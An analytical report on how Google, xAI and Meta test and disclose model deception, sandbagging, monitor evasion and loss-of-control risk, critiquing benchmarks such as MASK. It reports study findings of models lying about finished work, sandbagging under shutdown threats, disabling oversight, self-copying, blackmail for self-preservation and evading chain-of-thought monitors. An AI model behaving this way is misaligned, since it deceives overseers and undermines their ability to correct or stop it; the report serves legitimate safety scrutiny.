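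The cyber results took up about as much space as the misalignment results but are easier to check. Google disclosed that Gemini 3 Pro had solved two of the 11 challenges through an unintended shortcut, and explained why it counted them anyway. It also warned that the model had better tools than its predecessors, which makes the comparison less exact. The biological evidence came from more varied sources, including a preliminary laboratory trial in which novices used Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models. But most of that evidence ends in a written judgment instead of a score, so it is not clearly more precise than the stealth results.

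Gemini 3 Pro often scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the stealth and awareness challenges, and much lower on one called Oversight Pattern. This is slightly odd because Gemini 3 Pro was better at hacking and at some research tasks. The simplest explanation is that skills do not all improve together, but a more worrying possibility is that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

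Google used automated checks and read transcripts to look for sandbagging, and found none, although the model sometimes recognized that its environment was artificial. In one stealth test, it noticed an email with an impossible timestamp, attributed this to a "simulation artifact" and continued. In Strategic Rule Breaking, it considered whether the reviewer was a language model that it could manipulate with hidden instructions.

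These checks would miss a model that underperformed without writing down its intention. In Google's automated ratings, 99.98% of the model's reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about its output. Those figures are encouraging, but they don't measure whether the reasoning in the transcripts is complete.

### Evidence of what Gemini 3 Pro tended to do

The stealth scores measure only the model's ability, because Google told it to pursue a devious goal. In one challenge, Google told it to achieve the goal "at all costs". Two other results in the same report concern what the model tends to do.

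Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation by having a chatbot play a user facing a decision and measuring how often the model used manipulative techniques. In one condition, Google instructed the model to persuade the user. In the other, Google instructed it only to help the user decide, so any manipulation was unprompted. Versions of Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both conditions, but Google did not publish the rates.

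To decide whether the model had reached the critical level, Google relied mainly on a study of 610 people that measured how much the model could change their beliefs and behavior. Gemini 3 Pro did not do significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had evidence that the new model was more inclined to manipulate people, but it based the rating on the capability result.

The other result came from outside testers, whom the report does not name. They examined whether the model would deceive a user or developer about its actions and whether it would sabotage research when nobody was monitoring it. They found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

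Google's experts reviewed this finding and accepted that such deception could affect users in rare situations in real deployments. However, they concluded that the model was very unlikely to cause severe harm because it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. This argument from inability is reasonable for severe harm, but it doesn't cover the harm to a user whose coding agent lies about what it has done.

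The report does not describe the situations in which the model lied or give the rate at which it lied in them. Its table of key results lists the stealth and awareness scores but omits the testers' finding. Because there were no risk acceptance criteria for misalignment, no rate of deception would have automatically stopped the release.

More evidence about propensities appeared outside the model documentation. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests of Gemini 3.0 Pro, 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro. In one test, the model reviews a series of code changes, including an upgrade to a system for detecting scheming. A misaligned model would have a reason to weaken that system, for example by finding an excuse to reverse the upgrade. In some versions, the testers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models. Those versions test how readily the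 model acts on a goal it was given, not whether it already has one.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the end of the simple argument

Google's reporting changed considerably with its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a chapter on loss of control that includes an alignment assessment. The report is 217 pages long, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The Gemini 3 Pro report was 25 pages long.

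In the executive summary, which thezvi quotes, Google states that it cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. It reaches the same conclusion about the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The stealth finding is doubly uncertain, because the tracked level is itself defined by what Google cannot rule out. The finding means that Google can no longer dismiss a bad disposition by arguing that the model clearly lacks the skill to act on it, but it doesn't show that Argon can defeat human oversight.

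Google therefore turned to other evidence. According to thezvi, it built a platform whose monitors read its AI agents' reasoning and actions and can alert a dedicated response team. Google avoids training Argon directly against these monitors, since that could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Google also added an overall assessment of the risk of losing control.

This defense depends partly on reading the model's chain of thought. thezvi concludes from the report that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring of it when motivated to do so, with some loss of performance on hard tasks. That loss limits what the model could do undetected for now, because the most damaging kinds of sabotage would presumably be hard tasks. Under the 2025 framework, the model's ability to defeat monitoring would have been evidence about Level 2.

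The alignment assessment is Google's first in these documents to examine a model's propensities separately. It includes tests for cheating, specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose) and overreach (here, pushing ahead with a task the model cannot do). Google reports less overreach than before. thezvi notes that Argon recognizes when it is being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

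In one line he quotes, Argon decides against hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This would count as good behavior in a test, and it may be. But a model that refrains because it expects researchers to expose it might act differently when it expects no one to look.

In the Argon report, loss of control takes up at least as much space as the misuse risks. The loss-of-control chapter runs for 27 pages before the alignment assessment begins, compared with 12 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and seven on cyber risks, not counting the pages on safeguards. The assessment against the stealth and awareness level takes up about four pages of the chapter.

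thezvi welcomed the longer report but complained that he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also accused Google of switching the baseline between two older models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy. A favorable baseline would matter more for Argon than for Gemini 3 Pro, because Google's case for Argon depends more on how the model tends to behave.

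## xAI's use of an honesty benchmark for loss of control

In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule that it would deploy a model only if the model lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a public test of honesty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not published a rate of deception that would stop a release. Less than a year later, xAI had dropped its limit from its safety framework and changed how it scored the test.

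### Three versions of the framework

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Fortune (2025) reported. The card and xAI's first full Risk Management Framework are both dated August 20. In the framework, xAI (2025) covers two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. It calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", so it proposes to measure propensities that might make them more likely, mainly deception and sycophancy.

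For loss of control, xAI made deployment conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". For malicious use, it required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It did not explain how it chose either figure. xAI presumably knew that Grok 4 would pass the MASK limit, because the model card it published with the framework lists a rate of 43%.

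On December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a version that it said complied with the law. xAI kept both limits and added no others, though it repeated its promise to do so.

In the version effective June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) defines loss of control in the words of the EU Code, whose safety chapter it had signed. It promises behavioral tests, simulated deployments and monitoring after release. But this version doesn't mention MASK, sets no numeric limit for any risk, and refers to "risk tiers" without describing them. Outsiders can therefore no longer compare a published score with a limit, as they could under the December version.

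### How MASK works

MASK has 1,000 questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a procedure with three steps, which a made-up item can illustrate:

1. Evaluators give the model a reason to lie. A system prompt makes it a spokesperson for a tobacco company and tells it to protect sales. A journalist asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, and the model answers no.
2. Evaluators ask about smoking and cancer again, without the tobacco company. The model says yes every time, so they conclude that it believes this.
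3. They compare the answers. The model contradicted its own belief, so they count a lie.

If the model had declined to comment, the item would not have counted as a lie, because the model would not have explicitly contradicted its belief. The item also would not have counted as a lie if the model's answers in the second step had varied, because evaluators could not have established what it believed.

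Questions on which a model has no consistent belief or avoids a direct answer still count in the total, so the dishonesty rate can understate how often the model lies on the other questions. Suppose a model has no consistent belief on 200 of the 1,000 questions and avoids a direct answer on another 300. A rate of 43% would then mean that it lied on 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. xAI does not publish this breakdown.

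Comparing the answers separates honesty from knowledge. A model that is sincerely wrong about a fact has not lied, so a better-informed model does not automatically get a better score. But the method relies on the model telling the truth when nobody is pressuring it to lie. A model that hid what it knew in both conversations would look honest but mistaken.

### The scores from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

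xAI's sycophancy test asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user asks which element besides sodium, carbon and oxygen is in sodium bicarbonate, and guesses nitrogen. A sycophantic model agrees. The framework never set a limit for sycophancy.

| Published | Model | Dishonesty | Sycophancy | Against the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | 7% | Under |
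| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | – | Over |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 10% | Under |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | 13% | Over |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | 19% | Under |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 23% | Under |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27% | 4% | Under, on a modified test |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | 0.01% | Limit dropped, new grading |
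| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | 0.04% | Limit dropped, new grading |

xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1 a week after it published the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on LessWrong, reports the 71.9% rate and quotes xAI's reasons for considering the release safe. One was that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. That is a sensible argument about risk, but the limit as written had no exception for weaker models. xAI also expected people to use the model mainly for coding, not as a general assistant. This reason is less convincing, because a coding agent can run commands and change files, which gives it more opportunity to escape control than a chatbot has.

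Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), a short instruction to be truthful cut the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54%, still over the limit, without it. xAI nevertheless rated the risk of loss of control as low, and advised developers who needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves. The model card states in one place that xAI had put an honesty instruction in the system prompt, and in another that the deployed prompt contained none. The instruction more than halved the rate with reasoning, so a MASK score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

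With reasoning, Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the result does not establish that the true rate was below 50%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that training reduced both lying and sycophancy, but both rates are higher than Grok 4's, and the sycophancy rate is more than double. xAI may have been comparing the model with Grok 4.1 before that training, for which it gives no figures.

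The large improvement in 2026 is hard to interpret because xAI changed the test twice. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a modified version of MASK but does not explain the modification. It lists Grok 4 at 43%, the same score as in 2025, so xAI may have compared an old score on the original test with a new score on the modified one.

xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026), now also calls itself SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on July 8, with Musk promoting the model as "maximally truth-seeking". Six days later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduced "MASK-Rectified", a version of the MASK honesty benchmark that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it.

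There is a fair case for that change, since the model in the tobacco example might be playing a role without trying to deceive anyone. But MASK creates pressure partly by giving models roles, so a lenient grader could excuse most of the lies the benchmark was designed to find. xAI has not published both the original and rectified scores for the same model, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from changes in the model and how much from changes in the grader.

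Grok 4.6's rate of lying on the MASK honesty benchmark was nearly three times Grok 4.5's. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) omits the number of questions, but if each model answered about 1,000, Grok 4.5 lied roughly 7 times and Grok 4.6 roughly 19, a difference that chance would rarely produce. xAI corrected its MASK results five days after the card's original date, but the changelog does not give the earlier figure.

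### The biological, chemical and cyber results

xAI's capability results are easier to put in context, because the cards often compare them with people or with other companies' models. Grok 4 scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, and human experts scored 22%. On a test of finding mistakes in biological procedures, it scored 47% and the experts 38%. It solved 43% of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench. The cards have no human or competitor scores for MASK.

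In response to the biology results, xAI called Grok 4's biological abilities its area of highest concern and added filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that the filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry questions. When testers added hidden instructions meant to defeat the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. These rates show where the safeguard is weak, though the model itself might still refuse questions that the filter misses.

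The capability sections have problems too. For Grok 4.20, xAI writes that the model did worse than people on a test of genetic cloning, but its table shows the model scoring 67% and people 60%. The sentence closely matches one in the Grok 4.1 card, where the claim was correct. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI concludes that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the June framework it cites contains no threshold figures for either.

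By then the cards gave much more space to capabilities than to propensities. The Grok 4.6 card has six pages on cyber, biological and chemical tests, and less than two on honesty and sycophancy. xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model and reports that they corroborated its cyber results, but it mentions no outside check of the honesty score.

### What an honesty score misses

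A MASK score is relevant to loss of control because developers often ask models what they did and why, and a model that readily says things it doesn't believe is a poor source. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* therefore slightly overstates its case when it claims that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment." But xAI used the score for much more than judging whether a model's answers can be trusted. It made one honesty rate the only numeric condition for accepting the risk of losing control of a model.

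A high dishonesty rate does not show that a model is hard to control. In the tobacco example, the model lies because its instructions pressure it to. An obedient model might lie constantly under such instructions and still shut down when asked. A low rate is only weak evidence that a model can be controlled, because a scheming model would lie to protect its own goals and has no such reason to lie for a tobacco company. It might also recognize a well-known public benchmark and answer honestly to win its developers' trust.

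MASK consists of questions and answers, so it leaves out much of what a model might do as an agent:

- **Resisting shutdown.** The model has no shutdown process to interfere with.
- **Sandbagging.** If the model hides its knowledge consistently, evaluators mistake the false answer for its belief.
- **Sabotage.** The model has no code or research to damage, and an agent can do such damage without saying anything false.
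- **Exceeding its authority.** The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly through actions that a test of spoken honesty would not cover.

Even as a measure of honesty, a single score can mislead. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI also tested whether coding agents claim to have done work they never did, by comparing their claims with the actual files. Grok 4.5 scored 84% for fully true claims, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 59%. The other 16% may include honest mistakes, but this test is closer to how an agent would mislead its overseer, and the result looks much worse than a dishonesty rate of 0.67%. xAI reported the test in the coding chapter, and the Grok 4.6 card does not include it.

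Sycophancy scores have the same weakness. Grok 4.20 changed its answer only 4% of the time when a user suggested a wrong one. In another test, xAI gave the model pairs of conversations in which users held opposite beliefs on questions such as whether aliens are real. The model's replies differed substantially in 35% of pairs, about the same as Grok 4's.

### The broader tests in the Grok 4.20 card

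In April 2026, xAI published tests of some behaviors that MASK does not measure. It adapted Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, to build simulated situations that pressure a model to misbehave. The sabotage scenarios showed the model serious wrongdoing by its operator, such as a plan to flood a village, and let it act against the operator without being asked.

| Model | MASK dishonesty | Sabotage against the user | Sabotage against xAI | Helped with misuse in chat |
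|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 23% | 12% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1 | 46–49% | 22% | 12% | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% (modified) | 14% | 4% | 14% |

These figures allow a rough check of whether MASK scores track other misbehavior. From Grok 4 to Grok 4.1, dishonesty rose a little, sabotage barely changed, and help with misuse rose by nearly three quarters. All three then fell with Grok 4.20. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the first comparison suggests that the MASK score can change little while another propensity changes a lot.

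xAI does not give the number of runs in the audit. Some people might also want a model to stop an operator from flooding a village, even though it would be acting outside the operator's control. Grok 4.20's output mentioned being tested in 9% of cases, and xAI acknowledged that the model might have recognized other tests without mentioning them. When the model was asked what it would do without duties or constraints, its answers included desires to modify and propagate itself. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict its actions. xAI had outsiders examine an early version for deception and scheming but did not publish their findings.

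The next two cards have no sabotage audit and no measure of evaluation awareness. They also replace the heading "Loss of Control Risk" with "Behaviors".

### The case for a public number

xAI's original approach had a real advantage over the other developers' reporting. MASK is public, so researchers can run it on any company's model and check a developer's result. A published limit also lets outsiders identify a release that breaks it, as the LessWrong post did with Grok Code Fast 1. Without such a limit, nobody could catch OpenAI or Anthropic that way. A crude limit can be a reasonable start if the developer tightens it as tests improve and adds limits for other behaviors.

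xAI instead moved away from the features that made its approach useful. The 50% limit was already so loose that a model could lie on 499 of 1,000 questions and pass. By the time the dishonesty rate had fallen to 0.67%, low enough to meet a much stricter limit, SpaceXAI was treating it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The new grading also means that readers can't compare the score with older Grok models or with other companies' results on the original test. xAI could restore much of that value by publishing both versions of the score for each model, along with the number of questions and the system prompt.

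## Meta's reporting from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its safety framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks but not loss of control. A year later, its report on a new model, Muse Spark, had more pages on loss of control than on either of those risks. Between the two releases, Meta published a report on Code World Model, a small coding model, that gave results for one propensity but omitted those for two others.

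### The framework in force for Llama 4

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, works out how an attacker could cause each one, and asks whether a model would uniquely enable the attack. The first version had two danger levels, high and critical. 9to5Mac reported that systems at either level could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. A system was critical if Meta could not prevent the resulting catastrophe in the planned deployment. The Future of Life Institute found that version 1.1, from July 2025, still treated these attacks as the most urgent outcomes.

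These scenarios all involve an attacker, who might be a government or a small group with little skill, so they do not cover a model that works against its own developer. Meta said it also assessed risks outside the framework. The critical risks listed in the Llama 4 model card include child safety, cyberattacks, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones, but not loss of control.

### One propensity test for Code World Model

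Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The report is dated May 11, 2026, shortly after the first Muse Spark report, but Meta wrote it under the older framework and compared the model with open models from 2025.

In a section headed "Propensities", Meta says that unsafe tendencies can emerge without anyone teaching them and could do more harm as models become more autonomous and harder to oversee. It then reports a single assessment, on MASK, a test of lying under pressure that xAI also used.

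Judged on its final answers alone, Code World Model was honest in 52.6% of the 1,000 scenarios. That score counts cases in which evaluators could not tell what the model believed as honest, and excluding them lowers it to 44.8%. The two figures imply that Meta could establish the model's belief in about 86% of scenarios. The model would have met xAI's old limit, a dishonesty rate below 50%, on the first count (47.4%) but not on the second (55.2%).

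The second score rose from 44.8% to 55.5% when the grader saw the model's reasoning as well as its answer, because the model often acknowledged the truth in its reasoning and then gave a false answer. People who see only the answer would still be misled. Meta also tried a system prompt instructing the model to state what it knew and discuss any conflict with its instructions, which raised the answer-only score to 56.8%, but Meta had not checked whether the prompt made the model worse at other tasks.

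Meta had also tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction (failures of corrigibility). It left out the results because it considered the research "still too nascent for meaningful interpretation", but wrote that they had revealed nothing concerning. If Meta could not interpret the results, they offer little reassurance, and readers have no scenarios or rates to judge them by.

Meta's tests for misuse were much broader, with four sets of cyber tests and eight of biology and chemistry. Several of the biology tests included human expert scores for comparison. With 10 attempts at each task, the model solved 10 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench and did not fully break into any of the 10 practice machines. On a test of practical virology, it scored 23.8% and experts scored 22.0%.

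Meta justified releasing Code World Model partly by arguing that it was no better at hacking or biology than other open models, so it would add little danger. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, because an attacker could use one of the stronger models instead. It works less well for propensities such as dishonesty, because a programmer misled by one coding model is not helped if others are equally dishonest. Meta also compared the models' honesty and found its own similar to most of the others, except OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 87.3%.

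### How Meta tested Muse Spark for loss of control

In 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added loss of control to the two existing areas of risk. Meta announced the framework together with a new kind of document, the Safety & Preparedness Report. Meta has not signed the EU Code, but its definition of loss of control is similar to the Code's.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, has 22 pages on loss of control, 19 on chemical and biological risks and 15 on cyber risks. Another 44 pages cover the model's general behavior, including honesty, sycophancy and scheming.

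Meta did not try to list every way in which people might lose control of a model. It concentrated on two existing means of control, tests before release and automated monitoring afterward, and asked whether Muse Spark could substantially contribute to any of four problems:

- AI research speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than a developer can test for them.
- A model behaves differently in tests than in use, for example by sandbagging.
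- A model evades its monitors.
- A model disables or corrupts its monitors.

Meta acknowledged that it cannot reliably tell whether a model has aims that conflict with monitoring. It therefore assumed that Muse Spark had such aims and tested whether the model could act on them, much as Google had done with Gemini. In 26 challenges, Meta gave the model an ordinary task and a hidden one. Muse Spark completed both in 36.2% of runs without a monitor and in 8.8% with a monitor that read its actions and replies. When the monitor could also read its reasoning, the rate fell below 2%. Meta's rough threshold for concern was 60%.

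Muse Spark passed 4 of Google's 11 situational awareness challenges. On one of Google's four stealth challenges, which requires working out which emails a monitor checks, it succeeded in 62% of runs, well above the human baseline. It scored below the baseline on the other three. Meta concluded that the model lacked the skills to evade monitoring reliably.

### What Apollo Research found

Apollo Research ran most of the tests of whether Muse Spark would deceive or resist its overseers. When given a goal without strong pressure to achieve it, Muse Spark misled people or concealed information in 8% of runs on average. The rate reached 30% on impossible coding tasks, where the model falsely claimed to have finished, and 15% when another AI agent wanted it to lie.

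In harsher scenarios, the model had a strong goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes, and it learned that they would shut it down. Meta reports that the model then tried to disable oversight "at significant rates" and "often" copied itself to another server and replaced its successor, but gives no figures for either behavior. In a separate capability test, Apollo told the model to sabotage AI research by training another model to misbehave, and the model completed several short tasks of this kind.

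Apollo also found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. In its reasoning, the model sometimes named Apollo and gave the safety test as its reason for behaving well. Apollo concluded that it could not tell how much the results reflected real alignment.

Meta followed up by searching Muse Spark's reasoning during alignment tests for signs of suspicion that it was being tested. Meta found such signs in 17.6% of samples from public benchmarks but only 1.0% of samples from its unpublished tests. The model's training data may have included text about the public benchmarks, or the unpublished tests may have been more realistic.

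Meta then compared samples in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it did not. Behavior differed significantly on three tests, and on all three it was better when the model voiced suspicion. One of them checks whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the necessary information. The model correctly declined in 82% of the samples where it voiced suspicion and 57% of the rest. It voiced suspicion in only about 8% of samples, so removing those samples would lower the overall score by two percentage points. On a deception test, the model voiced suspicion in 36% of samples, and it deceived in about 1% of those and 2% of the rest.

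These small effects support Meta's view that awareness had not badly distorted its scores, as long as that awareness showed in the model's output. But Meta describes the result as 3 of 20 evaluations, although its table lists only nine. The 20 apparently include tests in which the output never showed awareness, so this comparison could not have found a difference in them.

*UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026), from the University of Maryland institute UMIACS, describes Meta's use of PropensityBench, which tests models under simulated operational pressure. Neither scorecard in Meta's report includes a PropensityBench score.

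### Sandbagging on questions about weapons

Meta tested whether Muse Spark would deliberately do badly on chemistry and biology questions if told the consequences of doing well. At the lowest level of pressure, Meta told the model in the prompt that the test would inform decisions about its deployment. At the highest, Meta told it that developers had terminated earlier versions for showing too much expertise and would do so again.

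Under the strongest pressure, the model's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points on the dangerous subjects and did not fall on general knowledge. The decline was statistically significant on two of the six sets of questions. The model reasoned about limiting its performance, or about how to respond to the pressure, in 15.2% of samples, up from 2.2% under the mildest pressure. When Meta explicitly told it to underperform, its accuracy fell by about 32 points.

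Meta calls the smaller decline "emerging evidence of self-directed sandbagging". Its summary omits this finding and says Meta did not find sufficient evidence of spontaneous sandbagging in its dangerous-capability tests. Both statements can be true, because the ordinary tests did not contain these threats and the model almost never voiced suspicion during them.

Meta tested Muse Spark for sandbagging on chemical and biological weapons tasks, where hidden ability mattered least to its risk rating. Meta had already rated the model "high risk" in that area, which sandbagging cannot explain. The lower ratings for cyber risk and loss of control depended partly on poor scores, but Meta did not run the sandbagging test in those areas. When asked directly whether a task was a safety test, Muse Spark correctly said yes for 66% of the loss-of-control tasks, twice the rate for chemistry and biology.

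### Whether the results affected the release

Because of the "high risk" rating, Meta could release Muse Spark only after adding safeguards that reduced chemical and biological risk to "moderate or lower". Meta rated loss of control "moderate or lower" from the start, so it did not have to add safeguards in response to the propensity results.

The worst of those results came from Agentic Misalignment, a set of 234 office scenarios in which the model can protect its goal or avoid replacement only through blackmail, corporate espionage or letting someone die. Muse Spark took the harmful action in 47.7% of samples, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Meta describes the model's self-preservation as "within acceptable thresholds", but its section on misaligned propensities does not give a threshold for this test. It does give reference scores for some capabilities, such as the 60% for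 completing hidden tasks, but those scores do not automatically determine the risk rating.

Meta accepted the result mainly because its chat product, Meta AI, did not let the model act as an autonomous agent. That is a fair argument, because a chatbot that cannot send emails on its own cannot carry out the blackmail in the test. The argument stopped applying in July, when Meta began offering a newer version to outside developers, who could build agents with it. Before then, Meta published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a shorter set of tests for a variant of the original model and also has a section on loss of control.

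### Muse Spark 1.1 and a delayed model

According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the newer version behaved much better on the Agentic Misalignment evaluation but was also more capable in ways that could help it evade oversight.

| Test | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Honesty on MASK | 89.1% | 95.7% |
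| Google's stealth challenges solved | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Average success on Google's situational awareness challenges | 29.3% | 55.1% |
| Cybench hacking challenges, one attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |

The fall in harmful actions probably did not come from an easier test, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same both times Meta tested it (51.4% in April and 52.6% in July). Meta said in April that it was working to reduce this behavior before any release as an agent, so the result may have influenced the later model's training. But Agentic Misalignment is public, and readers cannot tell from the score alone whether the model became less willing to cause harm or better at recognizing the scenarios.

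The rise in situational awareness is less certain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on those challenges also rose, from 41.3% to 54.5%, which suggests that Meta changed the test setup. Even so, the argument that Muse Spark lacks the skills to escape oversight is weaker for version 1.1. Meta kept the loss-of-control rating at "moderate or lower" and stated that the "high risk" threshold depends on capabilities. It could not rule out that version 1.1 had reached that threshold for cyber risk, and it added safeguards before release.

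The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* lists an incident, dated August 5, 2026, from a cybersecurity test Meta ran with an outside company, Irregular. One of Meta's models reportedly gained internet access through a configuration error and exploited a flaw in a real company's service. As with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the evidence came from a capability test that went wrong.

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay of a Muse model to safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If a propensity result caused the delay, it would be Meta's closest equivalent to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. However, the concerns could equally have been that the model was too good at hacking or that its safeguards were too weak. In either case, Meta's framework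 would already require a delay until the safeguards worked, whatever the model's propensities.

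## Why developers reported propensities so differently

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had all published some results on deception or loss of control, but they measured different things and gave the results different weight. The table compares one document from each company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses all five documents as evidence and summarizes them in a common format. "Misuse" here means the sections on chemical, biological and cyber risks.

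| Document | Behaviors tested | Numeric results | Link to the release decision | Pages on alignment / misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 card | Deception, covert sabotage skills, conduct in audits and internal use | Scores compared with earlier Claude models | Overall alignment risk rated "very low" | Not listed / 16 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card | Deception, misaligned coding actions, sandbagging, sabotage | Severity scores for coding actions; 0.981 on emotional reliance | Sandbagging is a research category with no threshold | 9 / 14 |
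| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro card and Gemini 3 Pro report | Stealth and situational awareness (abilities); outside tests of strategic deception | Stealth similar to Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 1 of 4 challenges; no deception rate | Below levels that had no risk acceptance criteria | 3 / 6 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 card | Lying under pressure, sycophancy | 46–49% dishonest; 19–23% sycophantic | Framework required under 50% dishonesty | 2 / 2 |
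| Meta, Muse Spark report | Deception, resisting oversight, sandbagging, self-preservation | Harmful action in 47.7% of forced-choice office scenarios | Loss of control rated "moderate or lower", with a threshold based on capabilities | 22 / 34 |

The page counts are rough because sections start and end partway down a page. Google's three pages also cover AI research. The Institute lists no page range for alignment in the Opus 4.7 card, but Anthropic's assessments were 30 pages long in May 2025 and 49 in September 2026. Meta's report has another 44 pages on general behavior, including honesty and scheming.

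Google and xAI have since moved in opposite directions. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon gives loss of control at least as much space as misuse, while xAI's card for Grok 4.6 gives honesty and sycophancy much less space than dangerous capabilities. A good explanation therefore has to account for changes within a company as well as differences between companies. None of the five plausible explanations fits every case.

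### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, is not entirely neutral. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey, and another is whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

For the July 2026 edition, the Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

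| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |

OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is just below a C+, which is 2.3. The Index lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

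The Institute gives no grade for how well a company reports propensities. It puts scheming and misalignment under an indicator called "Dangerous Capability Evaluations", together with bioweapons and hacking. Google therefore received the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic, although it had published much less about what its models tend to do. One reviewer did credit Anthropic's tests for scheming and misalignment, and two thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks.

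The Index's evidence sheets are more useful here than its grades because they show what each company tested and concluded. But they depend on what companies disclose, which the Institute cannot verify. They also need checking. For example, the sheet for Grok 4.1 lists no formal threshold for deception, although xAI's framework at the time had the 50% limit.

### Developers report what their frameworks cover

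Meta is the clearest example. Its Llama 4 model card did not list loss of control among the critical risks. Meta added the subject to its framework in 2026 and then published 22 pages on it for Muse Spark. In its 2025 framework, xAI proposed to measure deception and sycophancy, and it reported one test of each in the Grok 4.1 card. The other four companies in the Index (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had not published a framework, and the evidence sheets list no scheming results for their models.

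Google has come closest to giving this explanation itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, because Google's framework focuses on capabilities, the company judged manipulation mainly by how much a model changed people's beliefs, not by how often it used manipulative techniques.

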